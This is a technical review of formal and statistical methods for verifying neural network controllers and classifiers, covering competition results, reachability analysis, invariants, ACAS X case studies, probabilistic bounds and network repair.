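Flinkow and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of loss can greatly affect how much a verifier can prove. They compare several ways of turning a rule into a loss, including DL2, fuzzy logics and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the smooth logic that Capucci and colleagues proposed. The networks are image classifiers, not controllers.

One rule applies to images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The correct digit must keep the highest score even if every pixel changes by up to a fifth of its full range. Another rule applies to pictures of clothing and footwear, where each pixel may change by up to a tenth of its range. For a picture of a shirt, the correct label must still score higher than every type of footwear, and for a picture of a shoe, higher than every type of clothing.

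Flinkow and colleagues first searched for violations around each test image. They then ran Marabou on a random sample of the images, with a 30-second limit per check. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Rule and training loss | Search found no violation | Marabou proved the rule | Marabou could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing, DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
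| Clothing, QLL | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Digits, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits, Gödel fuzzy logic | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Digits, QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Marabou refuted the rule in the remaining cases. For the clothing network trained with DL2, it refuted the rule for about 32% of the images, although the search had found violations for only 0.2%. The search was even more misleading for fuzzy logic, where it found no violation for almost 95% of the digits, but Marabou did not prove the rule for any of them.

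The searches failed because they used the same loss as the training. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the slope of the loss becomes zero once a network satisfies a rule, so the search cannot follow it to a nearby violation. When Flinkow and colleagues repeated the search on the fuzzy-logic network with QLL's loss, they found violations for all but 0.3% of the digits. An engineer who tests a network with the loss used to train it can therefore greatly overestimate its compliance.

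QLL's results were uneven. The 46% for digits varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The 97.4% for clothing came from the softest version of the logic, and a version closer to the ordinary maximum and minimum reached 87.2%. On a third task, a network had to recognise the three visible faces of a die, and the rule required it to choose exactly one from each pair of opposite faces. Marabou proved this rule for only 14.7% of the images, though this was the best result of any loss.

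Training with QLL also reduced accuracy slightly, from 87.4% to 84.4% on clothing and from 97.6% to 96.1% on digits. The networks were deliberately small to keep verification feasible, but verifying them still took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

### Evidence from controllers

Results of this kind are rarer for controllers. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained a gliding-drone controller that did well under an adversarial search, but they did not try to prove formally that it satisfies its rules. The same kind of search gave misleading results for the image classifiers.

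The quadrotor benchmark in the competition comes closer. Its designers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that should fall at every step. Their training method was meant to make this decrease easier to verify. The tools proved the decrease in 68 of 80 randomly chosen regions and found a counterexample in each of the other 12. The training method evidently helped, but a separate proof was still necessary.

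The cersyve benchmark gives a similar hint. It contains two certificates for each control task, one from after initial training and one from after fine-tuning. Six of the 12 certificates passed and six failed, as expected if every certificate failed before fine-tuning and passed after it, but Ladner and colleagues do not report which six passed.

Both benchmarks include a model of how the system moves, so they check more than the network's commands. The quadrotor's model is a neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics, and the proofs hold only for that approximation.

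### From single commands to a whole run

A proof about the network alone covers one command at a time. Suppose a verifier proves that the car's network brakes fully whenever the wall is less than 5 metres away. A car travelling at 10 m/s that starts braking only at that point still hits the wall at about 7 m/s, even though every command satisfies the rule.

A failed check does not prove that the closed loop is unsafe either. The counterexample might be a combination of gap and speed that the car never reaches, or a bad command that a later one can correct. To find out, the engineer has to model the car's motion and track how each command affects the next state. For ACAS Xu, this means checking whether the aircraft stay apart, which none of the ten properties states.

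## Verifying the network and the system together

Reachability analysis combines the trained network with a model of how the system moves and calculates where the system can go from a set of starting states. Its guarantees usually cover only seconds of operation. A lasting guarantee requires a set of states that the system can never leave while the network controls it, and engineers can sometimes take such a set from an existing safety proof.

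### Calculating where the car can go

Reachability analysis follows this procedure:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands that the network can give anywhere in the box.
3. Calculate a new box that contains every state the system can reach in one time step with those commands.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new box.

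Suppose the braking car's network has a single neuron, u = ReLU(v)/2, so the car brakes at 5 m/s² when its speed is 10 m/s and more gently as it slows down. The network updates the braking command once a second. Each second, the car's speed falls from v to v − u, and its distance from the wall shrinks from d to d − v + u/2. The car may start anywhere between 20 and 22 metres from the wall, at any speed from 8 to 10 m/s.

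The first command lies between 4 and 5 m/s². With interval arithmetic, the new speed lies between 8 − 5 = 3 and 10 − 4 = 6 m/s, and the new gap lies between 20 − 10 + 4/2 = 12 and 22 − 8 + 5/2 = 16.5 metres.

For speeds of 3 to 6 m/s, the second command lies between 1.5 and 3 m/s². The speed is then between 3 − 3 = 0 and 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 m/s, and the gap is between 12 − 6 + 0.75 = 6.75 and 16.5 − 3 + 1.5 = 15 metres. The car never reverses, so this proves it can't hit the wall in the first two seconds.

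The boxes are larger than they need to be, and the excess grows:

| Time | Speed according to the box | True speed | Smallest gap according to the box | True smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 to 10 m/s | 8 to 10 m/s | 20 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 3 to 6 m/s | 4 to 5 m/s | 12 m | 12.5 m |
| 2 s | 0 to 4.5 m/s | 2 to 2.5 m/s | 6.75 m | 8.75 m |
| 3 s | 0 to 4.5 m/s | 1 to 1.25 m/s | 2.25 m | 6.9 m |
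| 4 s | 0 to 4.5 m/s | 0.5 to 0.6 m/s | −2.25 m | 5.9 m |

After four seconds the box overlaps the wall, although no real car gets within 5 metres of it. The intervals no longer capture how braking depends on speed, so they allow for a car that travels at 10 m/s but brakes as gently as one travelling at 8 m/s. From the second step onwards, they can't show that the car is slowing down.

Keeping the formula u = v/2 solves the problem here, because the new speed is then exactly v/2 and the new gap is d − 0.75v, which gives the true ranges in the table. Modern tools use more elaborate shapes that record how quantities depend on each other, and can also split the starting set into smaller pieces. But most networks and systems are not linear, so each step usually adds some excess, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

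### How far the tools get

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems with neural controllers. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table shows CORA's results on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, omitting the one on aircraft collision avoidance.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Running time |
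|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved | 4.1 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 s | Proved | 9.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proved | 8.0 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 411.6 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Cart and pole, smaller starting set | 4 | 10 s | Proved | 227.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Undecided | 5.6 s |
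| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Refuted | 5.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95.0 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved | 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted | 6.8 s |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, about twice as many as the standard grid-based computation of a safe set can handle. Reachability analysis can handle twelve because it follows only the states that the system can reach from a small starting set. The quadrotor's position and velocity may each start up to 0.4 away from zero in any direction, but its angles and rotation rates must start at zero. For the cart and pole, CORA shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

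The hardest case was a spacecraft that has to stay below a speed limit as it approaches another spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set grew so fast that CORA could not determine whether the controller was safe. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* that these methods still scale poorly to systems with many variables and to long time spans.

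Refuting a controller is often easier than proving it safe. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one breaks the rule, recalculates that run with rigorous bounds. It refuted the airplane controller and one of the double pendulum controllers this way. Both were trained by behaviour cloning, as was the single pendulum controller that passed. The "more robust" double pendulum controller had to meet a stricter limit than the other one, so its failure doesn't show that it was worse.

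### Guarantees without a time limit

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, writes that over-approximation limits reachability guarantees to seconds at most, which is far too short for a flight of several hours. Some of the competition's proofs cover more than five seconds, but none in CORA's results covers more than 20.

A safety proof that uses an inductive invariant has no time limit. An inductive invariant is a forward invariant set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. Showing that the closed loop can't leave the set in one step is enough to prove forward invariance.

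For the braking car, consider the quantity m = d − 1.5v. After one step the gap is d − 0.75v and the speed is v/2, so the new value is

(d − 0.75v) − 1.5(v/2) = d − 1.5v,

the same as before. The starting states all have m of at least 20 − 1.5 × 10 = 5 metres. Since the speed is never negative, the gap can never fall below 5 metres, however long the car drives. One line of algebra has replaced an endless series of boxes.

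Finding the right set is difficult. The set d ≥ v also contains no crashes at positive speed, but a car at 10 metres and 10 m/s leaves it in one step, arriving at 2.5 metres and 5 m/s. Learned barrier certificates are one way to search for an invariant, and reachable sets sometimes provide one too.

K-induction relaxes the condition that one safe state must always lead to another. It requires that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe one, and checks the first k steps from the start separately. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues used k-induction to show that a docking spacecraft eventually arrives. They made the problem easier by reducing each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and the largest starting distance from 150 metres to 5. Several reachability methods failed on the same benchmark, but training a certificate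 together with the controller produced a proof of safety.

### Proving the rule first and the network second

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide verification between a theorem prover and a network verifier. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, which specifies the commands a controller may give in each state. An engineer uses the theorem prover to prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for all time. The network verifier then only has to show that the network stays within the envelope.

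The main example is a car approaching another that is driving ahead at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other command only if the car will still have room to avoid a collision by braking when the next command arrives. This requires a gap d of at least v²/(2B), where v is the car's speed relative to the one ahead and B is its maximum braking deceleration. With B = 5 m/s², the condition is d ≥ v²/10.

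VerSAILLE checks before the car drives whether the network stays within the envelope on its own in every state of the invariant, whereas a projection layer would enforce the envelope during driving. If the check finds no exception, the envelope's proof of lasting safety also applies to the network.

The theorem prover also covers what happens between two commands, because it works with the equations of motion. An engineer has to do this part of the proof only once. After retraining the network, the engineer has to rerun only the network check.

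That check is harder than the ones in the main neural network verification competition. The envelope depends on speed squared, so its limits are curved, but most network verifiers accept only linear ones. The envelope also combines many conditions with "and" and "or".

Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, replaces each curve with straight lines on either side of it and divides the inputs into regions that an ordinary verifier can handle. The straight lines can cause false alarms. Between 0 and 10 m/s, for instance, the line d = v lies above the curve d = v²/10. At 5 m/s, the required gap is 5 metres using the line but only 2.5 using the curve, so a car with a 3-metre gap would wrongly appear to break the rule.

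Mosaic removes these false alarms with an exact solver. This is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each region where the verifier finds a counterexample, so the solver doesn't have to handle the whole network. Mosaic therefore finds every violation and reports no false ones. It also avoids checking the same inputs repeatedly. In one of the aircraft problems, listing every combination of conditions would have produced up to 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

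### Cruise control and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks by reinforcement learning. The larger one, with four layers of 64 neurons, gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes. After two rounds of further training focused on the unsafe regions, the network was safe except at very small gaps, where a backup controller could take over. Proving safety for all other states took 124 seconds, and the proof holds for any length of driving time.

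They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the same states. One tool, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety over a 0.1-second period, and the other three were inconclusive.

Teuber and colleagues then tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the invariant. Since NNV accepts only linear constraints, they had to leave out states near the invariant's edge, where unsafe commands are most likely. With one choice of settings, the check passed even for the original network, which was known to cause crashes. A rigorous tool can therefore give false reassurance if the engineer has to simplify the problem first.

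In another experiment, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input space. The network failed only under particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in training or testing because both used random gusts.

### Advice for avoiding another aircraft

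Aircraft collision avoidance is a more demanding test because real systems advise pilots on it. ACAS X is a family of systems under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its vertical version advises pilots to climb, descend, or avoid doing either. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace its large tables of advice, with a separate network for each piece of advice the pilot may already be following.

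Teuber and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that several groups had verified properties of ACAS X networks in isolation, but that later work still found flights in which the networks' advice led to a near mid-air collision. In their own study, they define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Eight networks, each with 270 neurons, were checked against a control envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. The checks covered cases where the other aircraft flew level and the two aircraft were between 6 and 40 seconds from a possible near-collision. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and verifying each took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and finding every region with unsafe advice took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network.

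In one example, the pilot is already following advice to climb. The network's advice then changes to descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more, although safe advice is still available. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

Even the two successful proofs are narrow. They leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and Teuber and colleagues found that these two networks also gave unsafe advice when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Each piece of advice also determines which network gives the next one, so a pilot can get advice from a network that passed and then from one that failed.

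The failures could have come from the tables, if a network accurately copied dangerous advice, or from the networks, if one copied safe advice badly. Teuber and colleagues report that Jeannin and colleagues had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, so some of the unsafe advice may well have been in the tables. But Teuber and colleagues checked only the networks, which doesn't establish how many failures the networks added. Comparing each counterexample with the table's advice would show this, since a failure came from the table if the table gives the same advice.

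The closed-loop competition includes a smaller version of these networks. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's own aircraft, which is descending towards that altitude. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

| Initial descent | Pilot accelerates at the middle of the permitted range | Pilot accelerates in the worst permitted way |
|---|---|---|
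| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how the pilot carries out the advice, so a proof about the network also needs an assumption about the pilot. At 28.5 feet per second, no advice could have worked, because even with the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows, about 10.7 feet per second squared, the aircraft would be less than 100 feet apart after two seconds. These states lie outside the control invariant set, like the car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s.

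A failure in this benchmark also doesn't necessarily mean a near-collision, because the aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting and are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the check ends.

### Training towards a proof

The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The competition's two navigation controllers are the same size and have the same task of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained in the usual way on individual states, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA proved both safe, but took about 180 times as long to verify the one trained on individual states.

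In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) make verification part of training. Their method trains a controller until its reachable sets are safe for one step, then for two, and so on up to a chosen number of steps, K. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the training loss increases with the size of the overlap. The method also stores starting states that came close to a violation and keeps training on them, because improving safety at step 20 can make step 5 unsafe again.

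If some starting states remain unverified after training, the method groups them by the type of violation and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. During operation, the starting state determines which copy controls the system. Lane following needed one controller, while flying a simulated quadrotor between fixed obstacles in two dimensions needed four.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five other safe reinforcement learning methods, including one that uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit average violations. The table shows the share of starting states for which they could prove safety over K steps.

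| Task | K | Starts verified, other methods | Starts verified, Wu and colleagues' method | Longest proof for all starts, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 88.5–99.8% | 100% | 8 steps |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 72.0–82.6% | 100% | 13 steps |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 0–60.4% | 100% | 14 steps |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 0–57.1% | 100% | 8 steps |
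| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 0–41.1% | 100% | 4 steps |

A low share of verified starts doesn't always mean that a controller is dangerous. With moving obstacles, one of the quadrotor controllers had no verified starts, probably because its reachable sets were too loose, yet 99.1% of its starts were safe in tests over 500 steps. In the task of avoiding moving vehicles, by contrast, every other method caused violations from at least 5% of the starts in tests.

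Requiring proofs reduced reward only slightly on most tasks. The exception was lane following, where the verified controller earned 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof over K steps is weaker than an invariant. Their controllers had no violations in tests over 500 steps, but those tests don't prove safety beyond step K.

Sun and Shoukry take a stricter approach and restrict training to controllers that they have already proved safe. They divide the states into cells and the possible controllers into groups, then calculate where each group could take the system from each cell. If a group could lead to an obstacle, they exclude it for that cell. During training, a projection moves the network's weights back into the permitted groups whenever they leave.

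For example, suppose the network in the braking car brakes at k times the car's speed, where k is at most 0.5. The car then needs 10(1/k − 0.5) metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the gap is 20 metres, every k from 0.4 to 0.5 is safe. If careless demonstrations lower k to 0.3, the car would need about 28 metres, so the projection raises k to 0.4. Unlike a projection layer, this projection acts only during training.

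Safety therefore holds whatever data the network learns from, but a controller trained on poor demonstrations may avoid every obstacle without ever reaching its goal. Sun and Shoukry write that reaching the goal depends on the training effort and the quality of the data, and that an engineer has to verify it separately.

### What the proofs assume

None of these proofs depends on how the network was trained, because a verifier works with the weights of the finished network. Unsafe data make a network less likely to pass, but they don't weaken the proof if it does. A successful proof also rules out violations caused by a backdoor that an attacker has planted, provided the trigger is a combination of measurements within the verified range.

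Unsafe or incomplete data can still undermine a proof if the model of the system was learned from that data. Wu and colleagues' proofs, for example, apply only to neural networks that approximate the motion of their vehicles and quadrotors.

A model can also leave out important behaviour. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control proof has no time limit, but it assumes that the car ahead never changes speed. In the competition's version the car ahead does brake, but the proof covers only five seconds and a narrow range of starting conditions. The following car must start at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres between them.

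Most of these proofs also assume that the network receives the true state. A sensor error can therefore cause a crash despite the proof, as it can with a safety filter. An engineer can allow for such errors by calculating the network's commands for every reading the sensor might give, but the sets then grow faster and the proof is more likely to fail.

Mitsch proposes checking the assumptions while the system runs. The formulas that describe the control envelope take little compute to evaluate, and similar ones can test whether the surroundings still behave as the model predicts. If the surroundings deviate from the model, a monitor switches to a fallback controller. However, the monitor can detect a deviation only after it has begun, and by then a car that was relying on full braking power may no longer have room to stop.

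## Searching for failures and bounding their probability

Proving that a controller complies requires a model of the system and a precise description of the network's possible inputs. Engineers often lack one of these, for instance because the controller relies on a camera or the machine's exact dynamics are unknown. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a supplier that sells a controller as a sealed program to protect its design. Engineers can still run such a controller, search for failures and count them. One failure proves that the controller breaks the rule, but a test that finds none supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, for that network under the test conditions.

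### Turning a rule into a search

Falsification usually relies on the margin from signal temporal logic, which is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that time, so a run that peaks at 119.6 has a margin of about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 has a margin of about −0.2.

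The margin of a longer rule is computed from the margins of its parts. As in the simplest fuzzy logic, "and" takes the smaller margin and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the stated period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "not" reverses the sign.

An optimiser then searches for inputs that make the margin negative. In the example, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds, describe a drive. The optimiser proposes these ten numbers, a simulator runs the car, and the optimiser uses the resulting margin to choose the next ten. For a neural controller, the numbers could instead describe the starting state, gusts of wind or sensor errors. The optimiser needs only the result of each run, so it works even if nobody can inspect the network.

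The margin can also be a poor guide for the search. Under another rule for the same car, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The margin is the larger of two numbers, the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the top speed in those four seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000, the margin is 1,000 at any speed, so it gives the optimiser no information about speed until the engine's peak is close to 3,000. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, call this the scale problem.

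### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

Khandait and colleagues report on a competition in which each tool had ten attempts per rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. FReaK was the best tool on almost every rule. It learns an approximate model from earlier simulations, uses it to predict which run would have the lowest margin, and tries that run in the real simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a large language model as the optimiser, with up to 100 simulations per attempt.

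The table shows how many attempts found a violation, with the average number of simulations they needed in brackets.

| System and rule | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Levitating magnet with a neural controller, settle near the target | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97) |
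| Same magnet, looser tolerance | not tested | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 0 of 10 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller, keep pressure in a narrow band | not tested | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

The language model found a violation of the speed limit on its first try every time, probably because the names "throttle" and "brake" made the solution obvious. On the magnet it did worse than random sampling. On the steam condenser, FReaK was the only tool in the competition that found a violation. Each of the other tools found none in ten searches, even though the controller does break its rule.

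*Internship Report* (Sekar, 2024) describes a training loop that adds counterexamples to the data for a cloned water-tank controller. The loop treats the controller as having learned the required behaviour once the search finds no more counterexamples. A better search tool could still find some for the same controller.

Some tools try to cover the search space more evenly. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which favours inputs that exercise new parts of the network as well as inputs that lower the margin. Part-X, another tool in Khandait and colleagues' report, divides the search space into regions and estimates the probability that violations remain, much as probabilistic enumeration does for barrier functions. Its estimate depends on a statistical model of how the margin varies between sampled points.

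### Bounds from test episodes

Random tests often miss failures that a good search would find, but they can support a numerical bound. If each episode independently has a probability p of violation, N episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

The filtered expert in the racing study had no violations in 120 episodes. Even if those episodes were independent, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.5%, the bound for 120 clean episodes. For larger N the bound is close to 3/N, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million.

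If some episodes fail, the same reasoning extends to the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, which is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. GS and colleagues calculate how many episodes an engineer needs to support the claim, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
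|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this bound a safe default for pass-or-fail results, because approximations based on the normal distribution can be too optimistic. The simplest of these approximations gives an upper bound of zero after any test with no failures, even one with only five episodes.

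The engineer also has to choose the controller before seeing the test results. Suppose ten controllers each have a true violation rate of 2.5%, and the engineer tests each for 120 episodes. There is about a 40% chance that at least one shows no violations, and reporting only that one would make the bound misleading. GS and colleagues use a stricter confidence level for each test to allow for the number of conditions they try.

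Sometimes there is too little data for a useful bound. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses such bounds to select safe data for offline reinforcement learning, but on some tasks the sample was too small to certify any selection. The method then falls back on a cautious, uncertified selection. When it instead accepted even odds as sufficient evidence, the controller's average cost fell from 58.9 to 18.0 on one task but rose from 3.4 to 43.8 on another.

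### One network, one set of conditions

GS and colleagues trained two networks to control a simulated four-legged robot under a speed limit, one with PPO-Lagrangian and the other with TRPO-Lagrangian. Both algorithms had the same limit on average cost. In 10,000 test episodes each, the PPO-Lagrangian network exceeded the test's cost limit in 80% of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian network never did. These figures are precise for the two networks, but they don't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is safer, because each algorithm was used to train only one network and another random seed might have given a different result.

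All the episodes from one network share its flaws, so more episodes can't make up for a lack of training runs. In the racing study, for example, all of the safest method's violations came from two of its six training runs. If an engineer trains six networks and all six pass a test, up to 39% of future training runs could still produce a network that fails it, at 95% confidence. With three networks, the figure is 63%.

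The bound also applies only to the conditions the test sampled. In the speed-limit example, 15,000 random simulations produced no violations, which supports a rate below 0.02%. But the car breaks the limit if the driver holds the throttle fully open and does not brake. Random throttle settings almost never do this for 20 seconds, but a driver joining a motorway might.

Sensor noise can have a similar effect. One of GS and colleagues' networks steered a simple robot to a goal past hazards, and failed in 2.9% of episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%. Random sensor noise of about 5% of each measurement's range raised the failure rate to 38.9%. Many of these were failures to reach the goal, but safety violations alone rose from 2.1% to 11.2%. Noise in the motor commands had almost no effect.

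The result also depends on what counts as a violation. In those tests, an episode counted as a violation only if its total cost exceeded 100, although the limit on average cost during training was 25. GS and colleagues also tested the robot under nine combinations of small disturbances to its sensors and motors. The upper bound on the probability of failure averaged 3.3% with a limit of 100 per episode, but 47.5% with a limit of 25.

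### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can bound the size of an error instead of counting failures. Suppose an engineer records how far a car stops beyond its predicted stopping point in 99 tests, and the largest overshoot is 0.8 metres. If the next stop is exchangeable with these 99, meaning that every order of the 100 stops is equally likely, each has the same chance of being the worst. The next stop therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest overshoot in the tests. The engineer can add 0.8 metres to the required gap without assuming anything else about how the errors are distributed.

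Xu and colleagues apply this idea to whole runs of a neural controller that must reach a goal and avoid obstacles despite disturbances. A run scores zero if it passes a check that includes a small safety distance around the obstacles. The runs are exchangeable because they are independent.

With 120 passing runs, conformal prediction gives a bound of 1/121, or 0.8%, while the binomial bound is 2.5%. The two can't be compared directly because they limit different quantities. The conformal bound means that if the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times, at most 0.8% of the repetitions would have 120 passing runs and then a failure. The binomial bound limits the failure rate of the particular controller the engineer tested, with 95% confidence.

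Exchangeability fails if conditions change after the tests, for instance as the brakes wear. Errors may also be much larger in some states than in others, especially when a controller relies on a camera. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) verifies such systems using conformal bounds that depend on the state.

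### Combining proof with sampling for camera-based controllers

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use proof to cover variations in scenery and sampling to cover the starting states. They assume that the vehicle's equations of motion are known. To model the camera, they train an image generator that takes the vehicle's state and ten other numbers, which represent features such as lighting and road texture.

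For a given starting state, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. Ma and colleagues repeat this for N random starting states. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starts that are safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The evaluation used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, the formula subtracts 3.0 percentage points from the observed pass rate, so it would guarantee only 97% even if every start passed. The exact binomial bound would give 99.85% in that case.

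The controllers first learned to imitate a conventional controller. Further training penalised rapid growth of the reachable sets and concentrated on starting states that were hard to verify. Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The method guaranteed safety with considerably higher probability than three other methods, including the verified training Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, and achieved similar rewards.

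The images were greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels, far coarser than an ordinary camera's. The guarantee also assumes that the generator can closely reproduce every view the real camera might capture. Ma and colleagues trained it on 20,000 images for each simulator, but adapted it to the miniature city with only 400. The assumption could fail in weather or lighting missing from those images.

### Failures in rare regions

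Training on unsafe data can make a network output bad commands in a small part of the state space, such as high speeds close to a wall. Suppose the car enters this region in one episode in a thousand, and the network fails on a tenth of those visits. A test of 3,000 random episodes would then have a 74% chance of finding no failures, even though a fleet that drives 100,000 episodes a day would have about ten crashes a day.

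An engineer who has the training log can test the states around its recorded violations. If these tests sample the region as the car would normally enter it, 59 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% there. Since the car enters the region only once in a thousand episodes, failures there add less than 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. With random episodes, the engineer would need about 60,000 without a failure to support a bound that low. But the targeted tests cover only regions that the engineer already suspects, and the calculation depends on knowing how often the car enters them.

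Falsification can help if the behaviour gets worse gradually. A clone that brakes too gently will stop closer to the wall as its starting speed rises, so an optimiser that reduces this margin moves towards a crash. But a network with a backdoor may behave normally until the complete trigger is present, in which case the margin doesn't indicate where to search.

A bound on failure probability estimated from random episodes remains valid for a tampered controller under the test conditions, because a trigger that rarely appears there causes few failures. The bound may not hold in use, where the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because an episode with a deliberately placed trigger is not exchangeable with the test episodes. Ma and colleagues' method would cover a visual trigger, such as a sticker on the road, only if the image generator could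 draw it, which is unlikely if the generator was trained only on images of ordinary roads.

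## Repairing a controller that fails verification

A controller that fails verification may have learned unsafe behaviour from its training data. The engineer can train a new network or repair the existing one, keeping as much of its behaviour as possible. Repair works on the trained network, so the engineer doesn't need to find the examples that caused the failure. The repaired network's guarantee may cover a few states, every input in a range, or every run from a set of starting states, depending on the method.

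### Changing the weights of one layer

One common approach treats repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise E + δ, subject to the rule at every chosen input,

where E is the squared error on sample data and δ is the largest change to any weight. Unlike a penalty, this formulation can't trade a violation for a lower error, because any solution that breaks the rule at a chosen input is inadmissible.

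Suppose a network sets the car's braking from its speed alone, u = wv + b, with w = 0.1 and b = 0. At 10 m/s it brakes at 1 m/s², but a car at that speed 10.5 metres from the wall needs at least 2.47 m/s². If w and b may each change by at most δ, the smallest sufficient change satisfies 10δ + δ = 1.47, so δ is about 0.134. This repair also raises the braking at 20 m/s on an open road from 2 to 4.8 m/s². Including the error E discourages such side effects, but only at speeds that appear in the sample data.

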